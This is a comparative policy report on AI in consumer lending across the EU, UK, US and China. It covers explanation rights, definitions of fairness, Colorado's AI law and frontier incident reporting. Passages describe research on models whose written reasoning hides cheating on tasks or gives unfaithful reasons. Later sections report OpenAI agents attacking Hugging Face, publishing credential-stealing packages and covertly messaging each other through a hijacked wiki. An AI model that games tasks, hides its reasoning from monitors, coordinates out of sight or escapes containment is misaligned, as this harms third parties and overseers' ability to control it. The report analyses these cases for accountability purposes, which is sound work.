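| Jurisdiction | What she can learn | Who can review the refusal | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The logic of the decision and which of her data the lender used | The lender's staff, then the data protection authority or a court | One month for the lender's reply, or three if the request is complex |
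| United Kingdom | Information about the decision and, on request, its logic | The lender's staff, then the ICO or the Financial Ombudsman Service | Usually one month for access to her data; no set time for the staff review |
| United States | The specific main reasons, and any credit score the lender obtained from a credit bureau | No duty on the lender to review; a bureau must check data she disputes | 30 days from a completed application; usually 30 more for a bureau's check |
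| China | An explanation, if the decision has a major effect on her | She can refuse a decision made by software alone | No set number of days |

### The EU: explanation as a step towards a challenge

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if the law authorises it or if she has explicitly consented. Where the lender relies on the contract or her consent, Article 22(3) entitles her to have a person at the lender intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

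Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made about them, because it mentions such a right only in its preamble. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars also doubted the right would be effective, since the rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

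The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed the right to an explanation on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

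The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the refused borrower could be told that the lender would have accepted her if she had not had the outstanding debt.

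The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake.

The right can be slow to enforce. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but more than five years later the customer was still trying to have that decision carried out.

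An earlier ruling, SCHUFA, deals with lenders that buy credit scores from an agency. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies could deny making an automated decision, the agency because it only calculated the score and the lender because it only read the result.

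Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if an employee genuinely considers the file. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also covers assessments that merely involve automated processing. It gives consumers the right to receive a clear explanation, express their view and have the lender review its decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the GDPR's similar wording is an important guide to what this explanation must contain, but not everyone agrees.

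Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person took part. If a lender bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the borrower considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give her this right, so it matters most in cases that the GDPR and the credit directive do not cover.

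The start date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is not entirely clear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in the first three sections of Chapter III but not Article 86, so on paper the article already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the article's practical reach depends on the new date, 2 December 2027, which is the safer reading. Even then, the exemption for older systems could keep existing credit-scoring programs outside the article.

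### The UK: automation allowed, with safeguards

British law followed the European pattern until 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the ICO presents the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A lender no longer has to fit a fully automated refusal into one of three exceptions.

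Strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health and religion. They could affect a lender whose model uses bank statements, because regular payments to a clinic or a church may reveal a customer's health or religion.

A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An employee who confirms every recommendation without reading it is presumably not meaningfully involved, but the Act lets ministers decide by regulation whether such cases count. They could therefore widen or narrow the right considerably without a new Act.

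Under Article 22C, the lender must give the borrower information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article does not use the word "explanation" or refer to the decision's logic. She can still ask about the logic under the UK's version of Article 15. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling into account but do not have to follow it. A British lender therefore has more room to argue that a short standard paragraph is enough.

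Article 22C sets no deadline for the human review either, though ministers can add one. If the lender stalls, she can use a statutory complaints procedure that began on 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The lender must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and resolve it without undue delay, National Law Review reports. The Financial Ombudsman Service may be more useful to her, because it can consider whether the lender treated her fairly as well as how it handled her data.

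### The US: reasons without a review

American credit law gives a refused applicant the right to learn why, whether a person or a program made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must send an "adverse-action notice" that either gives the specific main reasons or tells her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. It cannot simply tell her that she missed a qualifying score or failed to meet its internal standards.

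If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau, disclose the score it used and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. Sharma and colleagues list both Acts among the laws that apply to AI in American consumer finance.

Congress wrote these statutes in the 1970s, long before frontier models, yet they may give her more information than the European rules do, and sooner. She does not have to know that software was involved or ask about its logic. If the notice wrongly cites too much outstanding debt, she will recognise the mistake immediately.

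Neither Act, however, requires the lender to have a person reconsider the refusal. If the mistake is in the bureau's file, the bureau must investigate it. But if the lender's own model misread a bank statement, she can only ask the lender to reconsider or apply again.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have let consumers appeal harmful automated decisions, with human review where technically feasible, but the state has since repealed it. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) describes the replacement as a more limited law on "automated decision-making technology" that avoids mentioning discrimination. Borrowers in every state are still entitled to at least the federal notice.

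### China: a broad right with few details

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results to be fair and impartial. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Unlike the GDPR, the article has no exception for contracts or consent. But it does not specify what an explanation must contain or how soon the company must give it, so a lender could satisfy the wording while explaining very little.

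The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, also require a provider to publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of its algorithm. The provider must let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels it has attached to them. It must also explain an algorithm's use when it has a major effect on users' interests, and run a complaints channel with stated reply times.

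These rules apply to online services that use algorithms to supply information to users, so they fit an app that ranks loan offers better than a bank's decision to refuse a loan. In their debt-collection case, Sharma and colleagues list rights to view labels, change preferences and challenge decisions, but they treat the duty to file an algorithm with the CAC as depending on how the system works.

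### A right to object or a cure for a defect

In European law, explanation supports the right to challenge a decision. The CJEU reasoned that people need to understand an automated decision before they can give their view on it or contest it, and said the main purpose of the information in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR is to help them do so.

China's standards committee, TC260, treats poor explainability as a defect in the technology. Its Framework 3.0, of September 2026, lists it among the security risks of algorithms, next to bias and lack of robustness. Because deep learning is complex and its reasoning is opaque, people may struggle to predict an output or attribute it to a cause, and may be unable to correct faults quickly or trace who is responsible. These are the concerns of operators, engineers and investigators, and the clause does not mention the person affected by the output.

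If opacity is a security defect, a lender could largely fix it through close monitoring and quick repairs, and a borrower it refused might never learn why. But if the purpose of an explanation is to let her object, the lender has not done its duty until it gives her one she can understand, however well its engineers understand the software.

TC260's complaint that closed models are hard to audit is fair, though it also suits Chinese industry, since many leading Chinese models are open-weight. An auditor can learn more from a model whose parameters are available, but downloading them would not help the borrower find out about the repaid debt. The CJEU's objection to complex formulas applies here too.

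The contrast between Europe and China comes partly from comparing different kinds of document. China's data protection law gives individuals a right to an explanation, while Article 13 of the EU AI Act is written for companies that operate AI systems. In all four jurisdictions, the borrower's rights are mainly against the lender. None of the four gives her a right to make the frontier model's developer explain the model's output.

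### Can a lender explain what a frontier model did?

All these rights assume that the lender can find out why its software refused her. The easiest way is to ask the model. Frontier models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the lender could turn that text into a letter. But the letter would explain the refusal correctly only if the text is faithful, meaning that it describes what caused the output.

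Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning showed that it had used the hint. The reasoning did so in about 25 percent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and results from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to loan applications. But if a borrower's postcode influenced a model in the same way, the letter might well cite her income and omit the postcode.

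Training can make a model's stated reasons less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed the plan. A lender that trained its software to produce only respectable reasons could accidentally end up with explanations that leave out the real basis for its decisions.

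The reasoning of newer models is not necessarily easier to read. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, became harder to monitor. Monitoring is meant to detect signs of misconduct, not to explain decisions to customers, but a lender would rely on the same kind of text for its explanations.

Researchers can also look inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit. But when the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer was the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a lender that needs an explanation for every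 refused applicant cannot rely on it yet.

The most practical method is for the lender to run the application again with one fact changed, which is close to what the CJEU suggested and doesn't require looking inside the model. If the model accepts the applicant in four runs out of 100 with the debt on file and in 91 without it, the debt is very likely the reason, even if the model gives a different one. Changing one fact at a time can miss facts that matter in combination, and a file with 20 facts has 190 pairs to test and more than a million possible combinations. The lender also has to keep the exact version of the model that made the decision, which may be difficult if the developer updates or withdraws it.

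A lender can therefore usefully explain many individual decisions made by a frontier model, but only if it tests the model instead of just repeating the model's own explanation. None of the provisions on explanation described here expressly requires such a test. Regulation B comes closest, because its official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

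### Testing in place of explanation

Some people conclude, more radically, that if explanations are unreliable, the law should rely on disclosure and testing instead. A regulator could require the lender to publish its error rates and to run thousands of matched applications that differ in a single detail. This would reveal patterns that no borrower could see from her own file. It would also protect people who never ask for an explanation, who are probably the majority. And it would avoid the risk that a fluent but untrue explanation persuades someone to drop a good complaint.

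Testing can supplement an explanation but cannot replace it, because published error rates do not show whether a particular decision was wrong. Suppose a lender refuses 30,000 people a year and one refusal in 100 rests on a factual mistake. An auditor might reasonably pass the system, but 300 people would have lost a loan by mistake. None of them could learn from the error rates that she was one of the 300. She would have nothing specific to dispute, and the reviewer she is entitled to in Europe would have no reason to check the fact the lender got wrong.

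Human review can partly make up for a bad explanation if the reviewer decides the case afresh. An employee who checks the bank statements may find the repaid debt without knowing anything about the model, while one who reads only the model's summary will probably repeat its mistake. This is a reason to define the review more precisely than the EU and the UK have, and to put a time limit on it in the UK.

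Regulators could also bar unexplainable systems from some decisions. The UK government considered this early on, in a paper that Jain recalls in *How transparency, explainability and fairness are being connected*. The paper allowed for regulators to prohibit unexplainable decisions in certain high-risk cases. Its example was a tribunal decision that a person could not properly challenge without knowing the reasons.

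A ban of this kind would not necessarily keep frontier models out of lending. A lender could use one to read bank statements, then make the decision with a simple scorecard that gives a fixed number of points for each fact. The model might still misread a statement, but the borrower could ask for the scorecard and see that she had lost points for a debt she no longer owed.

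## Fairness: four meanings of one word

A lender's scorecard may be fully understandable to borrowers and still lead the lender to refuse one ethnic group far more often than others. Whether that is unfair depends on which jurisdiction's law applies, and the first difficulty in deciding is mathematical.

### One threshold, two groups

A lender receives 1,000 loan applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its software gives each applicant a high or low score. The scores are equally reliable for both groups, because in each group 90 percent of high scorers and 40 percent of low scorers would repay a loan. In group A 800 people score high, but in group B 400 do. The lender approves every high scorer and refuses everyone else.

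| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay (the base rate) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Applicants approved | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 720 of 800 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Good payers refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Bad payers approved | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

The lender uses the same threshold for everyone, and a high score means the same thing in both groups. But the lender refuses good payers in group B four times as often as good payers in group A.

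Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, set out three definitions of fairness that give different verdicts on this lender:

- **Fairness through unawareness** requires only that the software does not use group membership. The lender passes.
- **Demographic parity** requires the same approval rate in both groups, or P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). The lender fails, with 80 percent against 40.
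- **Equality of opportunity** requires the same approval rate among people who would repay, or P(approved | A, repays) = P(approved | B, repays). The lender fails again, with 90 percent against 60.

The lender could reach demographic parity without making more loans by approving 600 people in each group, but it would have to refuse 200 high scorers in A and approve 200 low scorers in B, and defaults would rise from 120 to 220. To reach equality of opportunity without refusing more people in A, it would have to approve 450 of B's 600 low scorers and none of A's. With this score, the lender can equalise outcomes only by treating people with the same score differently or by ignoring the score.

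A more accurate score would reduce the number of mistakes. But even a perfect one would approve 80 percent of A and 60 percent of B, so the dispute over demographic parity would remain. Each definition puts the burden on different people: good payers in B, high scorers in A, or the lender and the customers to whom it passes on its losses. Statistics can measure those burdens, but choosing who should bear them is a political decision. A score based on past repayments will also perpetuate an old injustice if people in B repay less often because lenders have long charged them more.

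Removing ethnicity from the data does not avoid the choice, because postcodes, employment histories and spending patterns can act as proxies for it. Danesi and colleagues argue that developers should start by keeping sensitive variables so they can see how a model treats each group. Their argument is theoretical, and a lender that follows it would need data that privacy law often forbids it to collect.

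### The EU: a right that developers must test for

The EU treats fairness mainly as freedom from discrimination, which Article 21 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. EU law forbids treating someone worse because of ethnicity. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

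The lender's threshold could be indirect discrimination if A and B are ethnic groups. Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim, so the case would probably depend on whether the lender had a less harmful way to achieve it. If counting rent payments would identify more of the good payers in B, the lender would find it harder to defend a score that ignores those payments.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers to do part of this inquiry before a high-risk system goes on sale. They must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article does not specify a measure of fairness, so two developers could test the same credit score, one for demographic parity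 and the other for equality of opportunity, and reach different conclusions.

A developer needs data on applicants' ethnicity to run either test, and EU data protection law normally restricts the use of such data. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use it exceptionally to find and correct bias. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a. It also extended the permission to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them, where the processing is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. A European lender in early December 2026 may therefore use sensitive data to check its software for bias, but the AI Act does not yet require this check because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties.

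### The UK: fairness as compliance with several laws

British law makes a similar distinction. The Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, disability and age, and forbids both direct discrimination and unjustified indirect discrimination. Under the Act, applicants in B could challenge the lender's threshold, but the lender generally could not give B a lower one, because that would treat applicants in A worse on grounds of race.

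Public bodies have a further duty, under section 149, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police that the force had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not need proof that the software was biased. A private lender has no such duty to investigate, so much of that burden falls on the people it refuses.

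Fairness has other meanings in other British laws. Data protection law requires organisations to use personal data fairly, and consumer law forbids unfair commercial practices, such as misleading customers, whatever their race or sex. As Jain explains, the White Paper expected regulators to define and illustrate fairness in their own fields. This suits a tribunal or a financial regulator, but a developer whose frontier model is used by banks, schools and employers has no single definition to test it against.

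### The US: equal treatment and political neutrality

Current federal policy would be much more favourable to the lender's single threshold. In Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, President Trump set out to eliminate "disparate-impact liability" (disparate impact is roughly the American equivalent of indirect discrimination) as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The administration objects that rights belong to individuals, and that employers who fear bad statistics will hire by race to improve them. The numerical example shows why that fear is reasonable, since the quickest way to close a gap is often to use two thresholds.

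However, an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue over it, though they can expect less help from the federal government.

The administration's other idea of fairness concerns what a model writes. Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology to keep out. It also requires agencies to charge a supplier for removing its model if the contract is cancelled for a breach of the principles.

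Trump's order gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. A government buyer can sensibly reject such mistakes because they are inaccurate. Neutrality is harder to define than accuracy. If a civil servant asks a model whether a gap in hiring shows discrimination, the answer depends on a disputed idea of fairness, and Trump took a position in that dispute by calling one side an ideology in the order.

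### China: prices, couriers and official values

Chinese rules cover some kinds of economic unfairness that Western discrimination law mostly does not. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms forbid online sellers from using customers' preferences and buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Under the same rules, platforms that assign work must protect workers' pay, rest and holidays, including through the algorithms that distribute orders and set working hours. An app that gives every courier too little time for a delivery may break these rules even if it doesn't single anyone out by race or sex.

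The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI are closer to a Western non-discrimination rule. Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health when they choose training data, design algorithms and run their services. It also requires them to uphold core socialist values. Chee notes that the Measures ban content that spreads ethnic discrimination alongside content that threatens national security. Officials can therefore stop a chatbot from insulting a minority or from discussing complaints that the state mistreats one.

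In its Framework 3.0 of September 2026, TC260 treats bias as a technical flaw with several causes. Developers may introduce their own preferences, deliberately or not, when they choose and weight a model's features. Poor or narrow data, careless labelling and uncontrolled synthetic data can also introduce or magnify bias. The committee warns that biased training content can interfere with a model's value alignment and lead to illegal output, so an engineer following this advice would look for political as well as social bias. Like the EU's Article 10, the framework sets no numerical measure of fairness.

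### How Colorado's law lost its central idea

Colorado tried to bring something like the European approach into American AI law with a 2024 statute whose structure Priebe and Riley (2026) trace to the EU AI Act. National Law Review reported that Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. Because this included impact, a company could be responsible for a result it had not intended. Developers of high-risk systems, and businesses using them in fields such as hiring, lending and housing, had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. The definition exempted AI used solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity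 or redress historical discrimination.

Colorado legislators could not agree on substantive changes to the law and postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing it to redesign its chatbot, Grok, to express Colorado's view of fairness. xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating conduct far outside its borders, as National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* explains, and that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive.

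The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with a different claim. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (Prentzel, 2026) quotes the department's complaint that Colorado put preferred demographic characteristics above "accurate and merit-based outputs". Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its civil rights division, called this the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case, according to Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle*.

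Both challenges had weaknesses. The 2024 text generally excluded chatbots that answer questions under a policy against discriminatory content, unless someone used them in decisions such as hiring or lending, so its high-risk duties would not have applied to most of Grok's conversations. The text also covered only "unlawful" impact, and a lender could have shown reasonable care by looking for better data instead of giving group B a lower threshold. But a cautious lender might have preferred the lower threshold as surer protection against a lawsuit, which is the incentive the Justice Department objected to.

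A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, but no court decided the question. LawFuel describes the block as a magistrate judge's approval of a joint motion, which would mean that Colorado agreed to the pause, while Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls it a temporary restraining order. The legislature then passed a replacement law by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

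| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Notice that a company uses automated technology in an important decision |
| Checks for bias | Yearly impact assessment and review | None |
| Rights after a bad decision | Main reasons; correction of data; appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Plain description of the software's role within 30 days; correction of data; human review if commercially reasonable |
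| Start | Repealed before it took effect | 1 January 2027 |

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the term "algorithmic discrimination" but confirms that developers and users of the software can be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws. It also specifies a human reviewer's duties in more detail than the EU or the UK does. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have authority to change the decision, and not simply default to the software's output.

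Colorado gave up prevention. The 2024 law would have required the lender to look for the gap between groups A and B every year. Under the new law, a refused applicant has to suspect discrimination and prove it, and she will see only her own file. The privacy group EPIC adds in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individuals cannot sue under the new law's own provisions, which only the attorney general can enforce. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time post.

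The lawsuits probably affected the timing of Colorado's new law more than its direction. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and a bipartisan committee had recommended the new approach. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the committee's creation to worries about overregulation, which it also sees in the federal campaign against state laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) attributes the narrower law to complaints from industry and the federal government.

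The dispute over Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination continued after the state repealed it. In July a federal proposal on state AI laws still singled out the ban, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the attorney general would hold a hearing on 26 October on rules for the replacement law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's challenge might delay the new law.

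### Does fairness belong in a frontier safety strategy?

When the UK government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said in its press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government's 2023 plan for the institute had listed biased outputs among the harms it would test, so ministers chose to remove bias from the institute's work.

Those who defend leaving discrimination out of frontier AI safety work can point to a shortage of specialists. A specialist who spends a month testing how a model ranks job applicants cannot spend that month testing for biological weapons risks. Courts and regulators already handle discrimination, while few public bodies can test for loss of control. A loan refusal may be reversed on appeal, but deaths in a pandemic cannot be. Fairness is also politically divisive. The US administration that challenged Colorado's law on constitutional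 grounds later persuaded six companies to promise better monitoring of their models. A safety agreement that leaves out discrimination may attract governments that would never agree on how to define it.

Critics reply that such a strategy protects the state from attackers but does little for people whom software has already refused, flagged or misidentified. That charge is unfair, because a biological attack would kill ordinary people, including those whom discrimination hurts most. The critics' better argument is that bias can start in the frontier model itself. If 50 lenders use one model that marks down applicants with certain surnames, those applicants will meet the same bias at all 50. A regulator investigating one lender may see a small local fault, and the lender cannot inspect the developer's training data to find the cause.

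Frontier AI policy also remains political when other bodies handle discrimination. The US government uses its purchasing power to demand political neutrality from language models, and China tests chatbots for discrimination and forbidden opinions before launch. Both governments have decided that some kinds of bias matter in the model itself.

The worry about scarce specialists is a good reason not to turn AISI into an equality regulator, but a weaker objection to simple tests that use access AISI already has. Its staff could test a model on loan applications that differ only in the applicant's surname, without having to decide what counts as unlawful bias. They could pass the results to the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the financial regulator, which can act against a lender but have no comparable access to models before release.

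## Accountability: who must answer, and to whom

If a regulator finds that a lender's software discriminates, someone still has to answer for it. The four jurisdictions differ on who must answer, to whom, and with what consequences.

| Jurisdiction | Who answers | To whom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer for a frontier model; sellers and users of high-risk systems from December 2027 | The AI Office, national authorities and courts | Fines, loss of the EU market, damages |
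| United States (federal) | Whoever an agency or claimant can show broke the law or caused harm | Courts and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Damages, settlements and court orders |
| United States (California) | The frontier developer | The Office of Emergency Services for reports; the Attorney General for breaches | Up to $1 million per violation |
| United Kingdom | The organisation using the AI; in finance, named senior managers too | Sector regulators and courts; ministers answer to Parliament | Fines and damages for harmful uses |
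| China | The provider of the service and its responsible managers | The CAC and other ministries, which answer to the Party leadership | Warnings, suspension, fines of up to 10 million yuan |

### Reporting an incident

Regulators need to know about an incident before they can hold the developer to account for it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California has since begun requiring them, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027.

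| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it threatens life | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement in urgent cases |
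| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Cybersecurity incident above a set level of seriousness | 4 hours for most network operators | Provincial office of the CAC |
| United Kingdom | No frontier duty | – | – |

The Chinese deadline comes from general cybersecurity rules that took effect on 1 November 2025. The Interim Measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities, but set no fixed deadline. An agent that deceived its testers without breaking into anything or writing anything illegal would apparently trigger neither duty.

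In the EU, accountability depends heavily on what counts as a serious incident. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper 2025). Legislators wrote it for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models.

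OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face does not fit this definition well. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice therefore also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither text binds a court. The Act also may not cover the model chiefly responsible, an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, also took part, and the Institute thinks this gives the reporting duty a firmer basis.

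OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public store of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company may have read the definition narrowly. If so, what the AI Office learns depends on how a developer chooses to interpret an unclear definition.

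OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving the incident report but would not say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". The Code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm, but nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. Outside researchers discovered the activity, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught.

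California's threshold is higher still. According to the Institute, a developer must report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer must be reported only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer must judge. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so SB 53 may well not have required a report. Under Executive Order N-9-26, Californian agencies must now recommend a definition that covers such cases.

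A developer's incident report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a brief description. The emergency office cannot use SB 53 to demand a technical investigation. State law exempts these reports from public records requests, although officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government (text published by CounselStack). The office's first yearly report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Johnson (2025) reported for CalMatters that this yearly report will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved.

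New York's shorter deadline and its test of reasonable belief make it harder for a developer to delay reporting until it is certain. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, according to Davis Polk.

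The Institute proposes that California require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to report observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. Reporting events seems better than asking a company to estimate catastrophic risk, because the company has an interest in a low estimate. A broad duty could overwhelm officials with minor reports, though, and companies may be reluctant to describe their mistakes to a regulator that can fine them. In aviation, people who report mistakes are protected from sanctions, and the Institute suggests a weaker form of this protection for the EU.

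In the UK, a company whose model leaks personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the ICO. But no frontier AI rule requires it to tell anyone if its agent escapes from a test and attacks another company without touching personal data. The business committee wants reporting to be mandatory for near misses as well as incidents.

### Who chooses the auditor

Of the three state frontier laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit. The FRONTIER Act would make audits a federal requirement, and the six signatories of the White House Accord have promised them. Under both the accord and the federal bill, the developer hires the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient to keep the developer's business, as in financial auditing. To address this, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, report each year on whether auditors remain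 independent of the industry, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill would also require the largest developers to choose a verifier from a list of those licensed by the government.

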